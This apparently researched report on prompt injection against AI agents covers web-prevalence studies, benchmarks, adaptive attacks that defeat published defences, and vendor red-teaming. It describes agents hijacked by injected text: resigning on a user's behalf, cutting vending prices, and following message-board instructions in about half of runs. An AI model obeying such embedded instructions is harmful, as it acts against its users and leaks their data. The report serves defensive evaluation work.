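A lack of published test results is stronger evidence that a developer did not test if companies that test usually publish. Suppose half of all developers test their agents with hostile content, and half of those publish the results. A developer that has published nothing then has a one-in-three chance of having tested. If only a tenth of those that test publish, the chance is 47%, so close to the 50% for all developers that the lack of published results is almost no evidence either way.

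The figures are also nearly a year old, and they exclude tests of the underlying model. Almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a developer can rely partly on tests the model's maker ran. Staufer and colleagues warn that these tests can give false assurance, because an agent's risks depend on its tools and on how much it may do without approval. For example, a model maker's tests with hostile emails do not cover another company's agent that is connected to a mailbox and has permission to send email.

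## How much hostile content appears on the live web

The worked example above assumed that one ordinary task in 10,000 contains hostile text. Several groups have searched the live web for such text. Calculating a rate from their findings requires both the number of pages they searched and the number that contained hostile text, but most of the groups published only one of these or neither.

### One page in 124,000

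In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variations on known commands, and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

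If an agent reads ten pages per task, and those pages resemble the archive, it will encounter one of these injections in about one in every 12,400 tasks. That is close to the rate in the worked example. A test of 2,000 such tasks would have about a 15% chance of including at least one affected page.

What an agent reads will differ somewhat from what the archive contains. About 45% of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, which an agent that reads only the page itself would never see. Injections were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, so a typical browser agent probably encounters them at a lower rate. But attackers can also draw agents to their sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers first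 raised their sites' search rankings. Common Crawl also contains little of the content behind login pages, such as the email and shared documents that agents read.

The 9,676 pages with injections were also clustered on 285 hosts, so an agent could read widely for weeks without encountering an injection and then encounter several in a single visit to one host.

### What the injections ask for

Few of these texts are attempts to steal. Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 confirmed injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, and sorted the combined 15,387 by purpose. The largest group, 8,469 injections, was meant to make a model produce garbage, such as random numbers. Thousands more were instructions to AI systems not to reuse a site's content, or attempts to expose automated visitors. Another 1,521 promoted something, such as a product or a job candidate.

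Only 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database, and 13, on ten pages, were attempts to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Even if all ten pages were in Common Crawl, they would make up one in 120 million of its pages. At that rate, an agent product that handled ten million tasks a day and read ten pages for each would encounter fewer than one such page a day.

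Google also searched Common Crawl and got similar results in a study published in April 2026. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to steer AI summaries, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep agents away. They also found a few attempts to steal data, mostly crude, and some commands to delete the user's files, which they thought were unlikely to work.

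The security company Palo Alto Networks reported more harmful intentions in the data its own systems collect. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by its research team Unit 42, classified 14.2% of attackers' aims as data destruction, while destructive commands made up about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. The page for a scam "military glasses" advertisement contained 24 separate attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve the ad. Another page told agents to send $5,000 to the attacker's account. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one in the advertisement had worked on a deployed ad-checking system. It did not publish how many pages it examined, so its percentages describe only the mix of attacks it detected and can't be used to estimate how common they are.

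Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports ten more examples found by Forcepoint, another security company. The attackers' aims include financial fraud and stealing API keys, the credentials that programs use to access online services.

It is less clear whether such attacks are becoming more common. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. The main numerical evidence is Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. However, Google published no counts, so the rise could be strong evidence of growth (if it was from 5,000 to 6,600, for example) or could easily be chance (if it was from 50 to 66).

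### Text that a deployed agent encountered

A company's own logs avoid one weakness of a crawl because they contain the pages its agent read. The attack tests in *BrowseSafe++* started from such pages, which researchers at Perplexity and two US universities collected from a deployed browser agent between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026.

The agent already had two filters. The researchers kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages flagged by the first, a classifier based on a language model. They also sampled up to 3,000 matches a day from the second, a list of 25 text patterns. Together these gave 1,152,315 candidates, or 1,092,957 without duplicates.

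After masking personal information, the researchers had three language models each check every page twice for operative instructions, meaning ones that try to redirect an agent from its task, whether or not they would succeed. They kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of the six votes.

Next, they replaced the real names and text on each page with invented equivalents, but left the injection unchanged. They paired each page with a clean copy, identical except for the missing injection, so that a detector could not succeed just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. They also checked that every injection survived in four formats that agents use, including plain text and screenshots. These steps left 32,187 pairs, to which they added 6,488 from an earlier benchmark.

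The 58,036 pages were 5.3% of the candidates, but this is not the share of web pages that contain attacks, because the filters had already selected suspicious pages and the daily limit had reduced the number of pattern matches. The researchers also do not report how many pages the agent read in total. Still, one deployed agent encountered an average of about 150 different pages a day with text of this kind.

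| Study | Pages searched | Total searched | Pages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl edition | 1.2 billion | 9,676 |
| Google | Several Common Crawl editions | 2–3 billion per edition | No count published |
| Unit 42 | The company's own data | No count published | No count published |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Pages read by one deployed agent | No count published | 58,036 |

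The agent's logs also contained material that public crawls tend to miss. Shared documents accounted for 17% of the pairs from live pages, and email for 2%. Data theft was also more common, and was the goal in 6,887 of all 38,675 pairs. Even if every pair from the earlier benchmark had that goal, so did at least 399 pairs from live pages (1.2%), compared with less than 0.1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues classified. Some of this difference may come from users testing the agent for weaknesses, which also leaves hostile pages in its logs.

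### Replaying and revising the collected attacks

Most of the attacks found on live pages fail when testers replay them. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these attacks, in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest for plain text, at 3.9%, probably because that format removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Some of the low rates in other formats are due more to pages being too long for some models to read than to models resisting the attacks.

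For the adaptive tests, *BrowseSafe++* gave all seven agents the same 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment with files, messages and invented private data. The automated attacker first tried the original injection. If it failed, one model studied the agent's run to work out why, and another changed the injection's wording, format or position, leaving the user's task and the rest of the page unchanged. The attacker then tried again in a reset sandbox, up to a total of 64 attempts.

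The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attacker succeeded, rounded to one decimal place. Some of the attacker's goals require only that the agent's answer contain what the attacker wants, while others require a change in an application, such as a sent message or an altered file.

| Agent's model | Original text | After revision, all goals | After revision, answer only | After revision, application change |
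|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

Changing an application was harder than changing an answer for every model, and much harder for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Attacks that try to change an application also most resemble the theft of tax documents in OpenAI's example. Judging by the percentages, about two-thirds of the tasks had answer-only goals, so the overall rates mostly reflect these milder attacks.

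The attacker succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks, even though it adapted to each agent separately. This suggests that some combinations of task and goal are easy to attack regardless of which model the product uses.

Real attackers usually see less of an agent's run than this one did, but anyone who can buy the same product can practise on their own account before attacking someone else's.

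### What this means for a test set built from logs

Attacks harvested from logs are useful because they appear where attackers put them and include cases that a tester might not think of. For example, in 24.4% of the *BrowseSafe++* pairs, the injection and the page had no language in common. Most often, the injection was in English on a page in another language.

However, replaying the harvested attacks unchanged can hide a product's weaknesses. At the 0.49% success rate, testers who replayed 100 of them against GPT-5.5 would have about a 61% chance of seeing none succeed. Revised attacks succeeded on 65% of tasks.

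Replaying harvested attacks unchanged can also rank products incorrectly by safety. The original texts worked on six tasks against Kimi K2 and 21 against Claude Sonnet 5, so Kimi K2 looked safer. After the texts were revised, attacks succeeded about three times as often against Kimi K2 as against Claude Sonnet 5. Harvested attacks are therefore more useful as starting points for an attacker who can revise them than as fixed tests.

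Defences built from past attacks have a similar weakness. The researchers trained a small detector on the collected pairs and used it to screen pages for the agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. But after 64 attempts, the attacker succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the detector. The detector raised the average number of attempts from about ten to 17. It also blocked some clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

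This protected agent also finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed an application. A test set that checked only whether the agent finished the task would have passed it in those 182 cases.

The attacks also change over time. The researchers labelled each injection by its type of persuasion, its place on the page and its goal. They had seen 481 combinations of these labels by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. A test set frozen at the end of 2025 would have lacked the 133 new combinations. But those 133 appeared among 15,479 distinct new injections, so the number of combinations grew much more slowly than the number of injections. The labels may miss some new kinds of attack, since two quite different attacks can have the same three labels.

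### What the searches miss

A filter can collect only attacks that match its criteria. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections directly told the model to abandon its task, but many of the phrases they searched for were such commands. They acknowledge that their method may miss attacks that are implicit, disguised, in other languages or entirely new. In *BrowseSafe++*, 96% of the pairs contain explicit instructions. Attackers may write that bluntly, or the filters and the three judging models may mostly catch blunt attacks.

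The format check may also have removed some kinds of attack. It required an injection to appear in every format, including a screenshot, and it cut the number of pages from live sites from 48,092 to 33,561. If an injection was missing from any format, the researchers moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again. Hidden injections were presumably the most likely to be moved or dropped, yet about 87% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' study were invisible to human readers.

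A broader filter would miss less but produce more false alarms. The small detector from *BrowseSafe++* wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML, its best format. If one page in 124,000 is hostile, a detector with that error rate would produce about 1,700 false alarms for every hostile page.

Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Palo Alto Networks recommends its own security products in Unit 42's report and benefits if customers are worried. Perplexity and Google sell agents, and both present their own defences alongside their findings. These interests are a reason to give more weight to figures with a published denominator, though they don't make the other counts wrong. Khodayari and colleagues publish a denominator, and their listed affiliations are a US university and a German research centre, apart from one independent researcher.

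A site can also serve hostile text only to particular agents, in which case a crawler would see a clean page. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a recent case in which a developer was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent when some ordinary queries began to return errors. The errors contained instructions for the agent to provide the computer's login name, an email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and operating instructions, none of which the queries needed.

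The developer checked that the responses came from Alibaba Cloud's servers and found that they appeared only when a request carried the tool's exact identifier. When the developer changed the identifier slightly, the servers returned ordinary error messages. Another user could not reproduce the behaviour.

On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts and described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said it would use the information only for security, and promised to stop delivering countermeasures in the form of prompts. The developer's agent did not hand over the data, and there is no public evidence that any other agent did. The company has not said whether it received any data.

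Whatever its purpose, the text was a request for agents to disclose information without their users' permission, and it arrived through a genuine connection to a supplier the user had chosen. A test that put hostile text only on strangers' websites would miss this route, and ordinary testing might not trigger the text either. Alibaba Cloud blamed a high rate of requests, and the developer's errors began after about an hour of normal use, but a single request with the right identifier later produced the same response.

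## What benchmark experiments show about fixed and adaptive attacks

A company that has no logs of attacks can test its agent on a benchmark published by researchers, which is a ready-made set of tasks and attacks that anyone can run. Researchers have also tested whether agents and defences that resist a benchmark's stock attacks still resist those attacks after an attacker revises them.

### How an agent security benchmark works

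The usual starting point is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated environments: an office suite with email, a calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data and tools for actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

Every test case has a user task, an attacker's goal and an insertion point, which is the place in some content where the attacker's text goes. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The insertion point has to be somewhere a stranger could plausibly write and the agent will look, such as the bill. To make sure the agent would look there, Debenedetti and colleagues recorded the tool calls that each user task requires.

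After the run, a program inspects the agent's answer and the simulated bank's records. It checks separately whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got any money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose to judge runs with programs instead of a language model because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judging model.

The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. The office suite has 40 user tasks and six goals, which makes 240 cases. The four environments together have 629 cases, built from only 97 user tasks and 27 goals. A later version has over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). It also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check that the agent can carry it out at all.

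Besides the attack success rate, AgentDojo has two scores for usefulness. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

Evaluators can use these two scores to identify an agent that resists attacks only by doing nothing. The first results showed a milder version of this problem. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried.

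Those first results came mainly from one generic attack text with the attacker's goal filled in. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a defence against any specific attack is extremely easy to build, and they designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks. Many later papers have only rerun the attacks that came with it.

### Other benchmarks, and where current models stand

InjecAgent, also from 2024, is simpler. In each of its 1,054 cases, the model receives one prepared tool output containing an attack and does not have to plan a task or decide what to read. Agent Security Bench (2025) runs agents with tools in ten kinds of application. AgentDyn (2026) extends AgentDojo with longer, more open-ended tasks, in which the content an agent reads may also contain legitimate instructions it should follow.

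Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, ran three recent open-weight models on three of these benchmarks. The table shows how often the stock attacks succeeded against each model without added defences, and how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks each model completed.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | InjecAgent attacks | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDyn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 84.5% | 1.0% | 39.5% | 53.4% |
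| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 48.5% | 26.7% | 11.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.7% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

No InjecAgent attack succeeds against Qwen3.8-27B, so the benchmark cannot show whether a defence improves that model. But in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that InjecAgent's attacks succeeded 42.4% of the time against Qwen3-4B, an earlier and much smaller Qwen model, and Agent Security Bench's attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time.

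A low attack success rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Attacks on Gemma almost never succeeded on InjecAgent, but about two in five succeeded on AgentDojo. Gemma and Nemotron also rank in opposite order for safety on the two benchmarks. Nemotron completes fewer than half of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks, so some of its apparent resistance there may come from being unable to carry out the attacker's instructions.

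AgentDojo is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran it on 13 models from six providers. But its stock attacks are becoming less effective too. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDojo's main stock attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only one of 389 cases (0.3%). Any defence added to that model would appear to work almost perfectly against this attack, even if it did nothing.

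### Three criticisms

The survey by Wang and colleagues covers five benchmarks: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and two older ones designed for models without tools. All five use template attacks, which are standard texts with the attacker's goal filled in. Research on attacks has gone beyond templates, and 14 of the 37 attack papers in the survey use a program to search for effective texts. Wang and colleagues think this mismatch gives developers "a false sense of security".

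Wang and colleagues also object that in benchmark tasks, the user's request usually settles in advance what the agent should do. If a user asks an agent to follow the setup instructions in a file, the agent cannot plan its work until it has read the file. A defence that made the agent ignore all instructions in files would stop it from completing this task, but would not lower the agent's score on a benchmark without such tasks. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed cannot handle tasks of this kind.

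Researchers built a benchmark to measure the problem and tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini. One, Progent, restricts which tools the agent may call. It stopped nearly all attacks that tried to make the agent use a different tool, but the agent then completed fewer than 30% of its ordinary tasks.

This criticism goes too far when applied to AgentDojo. Ma and colleagues classified 57 of AgentDojo's user tasks by hand. In 36 of them, the agent must take some detail, such as an amount or a recipient, from what it reads. In another four, it must read the content to find out what the task is. A fairer criticism is that AgentDojo has too few tasks of this last kind, which turn out to be the most dangerous. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, the stock attack succeeded in 87.5% of the cases built on those four tasks, compared with 43.3% of the cases in which the user had specified everything. The first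 figure rests on only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared on other models. Tests that use only precise requests will therefore probably underestimate how often attacks succeed.

The last criticism is that the scoring is coarse. Four of the five benchmarks rely mainly on a pass-or-fail check of a tool call, an exact text or the final state of the environment. An attack that does harm slightly differently from how the checker expects counts as a failed attack, so the measured success rate may be too low. Wang and colleagues would prefer to examine every step the agent took. Automating that is harder without a language model as judge, and using one brings back the risk that the attack fools the judge.

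### Twelve defences attacked again

The most direct evidence about fixed attacks comes from experiments that take a defence with a good score and let an attacker adapt to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this with 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two mainly jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. For most of the 12, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

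On AgentDojo, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than stock attacks against three of the defences. Spotlighting marks off untrusted content, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Against these two, the stock attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while the adaptive attack's success rate exceeded 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with stock attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack.

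Detectors did little better, with attack success rates of over 90% against three of them and 71% against a fourth, PIGuard. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the two runs. On the model Llama-3.3-70B, an attacker with no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of how it worked succeeded 95%.

These attackers had advantages that most criminals lack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave them large amounts of computing power, and those attacking detectors could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard that was. The experiment shows that Littlewood and colleagues' security function R(e) is low when the effort *e* is large, but not how quickly it falls as *e* increases. Nasr and colleagues also caution against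 comparing the 12 rates, because they tested each defence largely on the tasks its developers had used.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found attacks that the automated search missed. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants together succeeded in all of them.

### A cheaper attacker

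Ma and colleagues tested an attack that needs much less computing power, so their work is relevant even to a company that may reasonably expect attackers to have limited resources. Their program, AutoDojo, uses a language model to rewrite attacks on AgentDojo's tasks. It receives only the success rate of each text, and no information about the agent or its defence. For each combination of an attacker's goal and an insertion point, it generates six new texts and keeps the best.

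In AutoDojo, each attack text has to work on many users. If several user tasks involve reading the same document, AutoDojo counts how many of those tasks the text hijacks. It therefore searches for the maximum in the earlier formula for an attacker who sends one text to many users.

Ma and colleagues used 389 cases from the bank, Slack and travel environments. They left out the office suite because the agents in their early trials completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of its cases. On GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, the stock attack succeeded in none of the cases, while AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 28.0%, or about 109.

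By the rule of three, no successes in 389 trials would put the attack success rate below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. The true rate for slightly different texts was about 36 times higher. The rule is sound, but all 389 trials used the same template with 21 different goals filled in, so they tested only one wording across many situations.

Extra attempts explain little of the increase in this experiment. When Ma and colleagues cut the number of new texts from six to two, the success rate fell only from 28.0% to 26.0%, and when they raised it to 12, the rate rose only to 30.8%. This helps answer a question that *BrowseSafe++* left open about how much of an adaptive attacker's advantage comes from extra attempts. AutoDojo started from published attacks and had a general description of the kinds of defence it might face, so the new texts were not random rewordings.

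GPT-4o-mini is an old model and an easy target. With PIGuard, the rate rose from zero to only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and to 8.2% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much stronger model. The small number of attempts allowed may partly explain these lower figures.

PIGuard had a perfect score against the stock attack, but it also removed so much harmless content that DeepSeek-v4-Pro's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

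Defences that track where information came from held up better than those that try to recognise hostile wording. CaMeL and a newer system, ROPE, both track the source of each piece of information, which does not change when an attack is reworded. If their rules are right, they block sensitive actions that rely on untrusted content. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of ordinary performance on four of the five models in the main comparison. Some of AutoDojo's authors also developed ROPE, so its good result should be treated with caution. However, two of them also developed PIGuard, and they reported its failure prominently.

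### When the ranking changes

In *BrowseSafe++*, tests with fixed attacks ranked some agents in the wrong order. Results from He and colleagues suggest that such tests can also misrank defences. They tested seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B, first with five kinds of fixed attack on 420 AgentDojo cases, and then with six automated adaptive attackers on 40 cases. The attacker that usually did best had 200 tries at each case.

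That attacker succeeded against PIGuard in 50.0% of cases, whereas no fixed attack had succeeded in more than 5.7%. The two figures are not directly comparable because He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, picked from those in which the undefended model had already proved vulnerable. Running them on all 420 would have been too expensive. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 50.0% figure is roughly 35% to 65%.

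The undefended model is a fairer comparison because its results come from the same 40 cases. The table shows success rates averaged over the five fixed attacks and the six adaptive ones.

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Fixed attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 chosen cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
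| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |

PIGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks to a tenth but made no measurable difference to adaptive ones, so it fell from best of the seven defenses to worst. Sandwiching rose from fifth to second. With only 40 cases, small differences in the last column mean little, but PIGuard fell too far to dismiss the change.

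Sandwiching's second place does not make it safe either, since Nasr and colleagues broke it more than 95% of the time with a stronger attack and a different set-up. Adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard 28%, 50% and 71% of the time in the three experiments, which used different models, cases and budgets, so none of these figures is a general success rate. All three rates are far higher than the fixed attacks had suggested.

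He and colleagues also present their own defence, RETA, which trains the model to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. Fixed and adaptive attacks succeeded against it 2.9% of the time on average, and the highest success rate was 7.5%, or three of the 40 cases. Part of the improvement came from the variety of attacks used in training. A version trained only on fixed attacks was still vulnerable to the strongest adaptive attacker in half the cases. These are good results, but RETA's developers ran the tests, and an outside team trying to break it might succeed more often.

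### What fixed attacks are good for

Fixed attack sets need far fewer agent runs than adaptive attacks. Testing one fixed attack on He and colleagues' 420 cases takes 420 runs. Their strongest adaptive attacker could use up to 8,000 runs on 40 cases, and would have to start again for every new defence.

Because the texts stay the same, a company can also rerun the set after each change to its product and quickly see whether an attack that used to fail now works.

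Only a bad result on a fixed set of attacks is conclusive. Stock attacks succeed against Gemma in 39.5% of AgentDojo cases, which is enough to show that an agent built on it needs protection. Stock attacks are sometimes stronger than adaptive ones. Against some weak defences, AutoDojo's texts did worse than the original attack, partly because Ma and colleagues required them to differ from it. Testers who run both kinds of attack can count a case as vulnerable if either succeeds, as Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes do when they combine several attacks.

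A fixed set of known attacks is also a sensible way to measure protection against the blunt commands that make up most of the injections collected on the live web. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, even though a determined attacker can get past them.

Developers make a mistake when they assume that a defence that stops static attacks, meaning texts chosen without reference to the model under attack, will also stop adaptive attackers. RAISED, a defence developed by Dhouib and colleagues, trains a model to respond to a document containing an attack as it would have responded to the clean document. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of stock attacks against Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks that Gemma completed fell by only one percentage point. Dhouib and colleagues claim robustness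 only to static attacks and describe robustness to adaptive attackers as an open question.

### When an adaptive attack fails

Dhouib and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, PISmith, a program that learns by trial and error which texts work. It never succeeded against most of their combinations of model and defence, so it had no signal to distinguish promising texts from hopeless ones and could not improve.

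Dhouib and colleagues left the failed runs out of their results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Some developers would have published those runs as an attack success rate of zero.

Ma and colleagues' experiments support that caution. They gave AutoDojo and four earlier adaptive attackers, including PISmith, the same number of runs against GPT-4o-mini defended by PIGuard. The best of the four had an attack success rate of 18.1%, compared with 28.0% for AutoDojo. When they trained PISmith for as long as its developers recommend, it improved substantially against most defences. A tester who used a weaker attacker, or trained it for less time, would have reported the same product as safer.

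The same problem appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study that broke 13 defences, all of which their own developers had already tested with adaptive attacks.

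## What vendors' own attack campaigns found

The companies that make language models can build stronger attackers than most researchers can, because they have more computing power, know how their own defences work, and can read reasoning that their models hide from users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all attack their own models and agents, and they do much of this testing before release. Their results suggest that a test can contain a great deal of hostile text and still miss a kind of attack that works.

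### ChatGPT Atlas before and after launch

OpenAI says it had been building defences for browser agents long before it launched Atlas in October 2025, and it also ran a human red-teaming campaign. On 22 December, it announced that its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injection. OpenAI trained the agent to resist these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and sent the new version to all Atlas users.

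The automated attacker is a language model that learned from its own successes and failures. It could test attacks on a simulation of the agent and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. It found strategies that appeared in neither the human campaign nor reports from outside OpenAI. Most earlier automated red teaming had found simple failures, such as one unintended tool call, but this attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

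In one of its attacks, an email in the user's inbox contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email while doing this, treats the instructions as genuine, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

Any tester could have thought of a hostile email as a route for attacking the agent in this example, since it reads mail from strangers and can send mail for its user. If the new class of attacks used equally familiar routes, human testers could have tried every route and missed the class only because none of the attack texts they wrote worked.

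This sequence rules out the simplest explanation, that OpenAI tested Atlas only on ordinary use. It is weaker evidence that the launch tests were poor. OpenAI does not say whether the new attacks would have worked on the version it launched, when the human campaign took place, or how often the attacks succeeded before and after the update. Nobody outside the company had reported these strategies, so the human testers did no worse on this point than the public did in the first two months. Any search that continues after launch will also find attacks that the earlier search missed, if any remain.

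### GPT-Red

Human red teaming is slow, and people cannot write enough varied attacks to train a model on. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker meant to solve both problems. OpenAI uses this attacker to look for weaknesses before release and to generate attacks for training its models to resist them. It used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers cannot use it.

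To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, OpenAI rebuilt the environments from a public competition in indirect prompt injection. Human red teamers and GPT-Red each attacked an agent running GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

In at least 71% of the scenarios, therefore, GPT-Red found a working attack and the humans did not. A company that relied on the human testers would have recorded those scenarios as safe. But OpenAI does not report how many attempts each side made or how long the humans had, so part of the gap may be due to GPT-Red trying more times or for longer. GPT-5.1 was also several generations old by then.

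OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real product, an agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated agent that closely resembled it. Then it attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to the $0.50 minimum, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results in July 2026.

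This result covers only one agent, and few attackers would have such a good simulation. But GPT-Red's failed attempts took place in the simulation, where the live agent's operators would not have detected them. This weakens the common reassurance about adaptive tests that real attackers risk detection each time they fail.

### What the 0.05% failure rate measures

After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI also says the model's general abilities did not decline and it did not start refusing legitimate requests, so the improvement does not come from the agent doing less.

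Direct attacks come from the user, so the 0.05% figure doesn't cover hostile emails or web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% before it. If the earlier figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol, the card's main comparison model, then Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, about 75 times its failure rate on direct ones, although the two sets of attacks differ.

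An average can also hide a weakness to one kind of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct attack that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI says only that this class succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time, which could still be many times the overall average of 0.05%. As with Atlas, an automated attacker found a serious vulnerability that apparently nobody at OpenAI had known about.

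Another problem is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker it later used to test the model. OpenAI ran the test in environments it had kept out of training, but a model could still learn to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. For some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI addresses this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it did not use to generate training data. For prompt injection, the best check is a set of attacks written by outsiders, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on one such set, from the security company Gray Swan.

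GPT-5.6 Sol did even worse in a test that OpenAI counts as an alignment test and reports separately from prompt injection. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, but no internet connection. The board already contained instructions to behave improperly, for example by disclosing private information or approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra read and interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

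OpenAI designed this test to provoke bad behaviour and revised it repeatedly, so 52% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Still, the same model apparently resisted 96% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's main test. The texts on the board were hostile by any ordinary definition, yet a tester who had seen only the main result would not have predicted that they would work half the time. OpenAI based this testing partly on lessons from a recent incident.

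### Anthropic's results in coding and computer use

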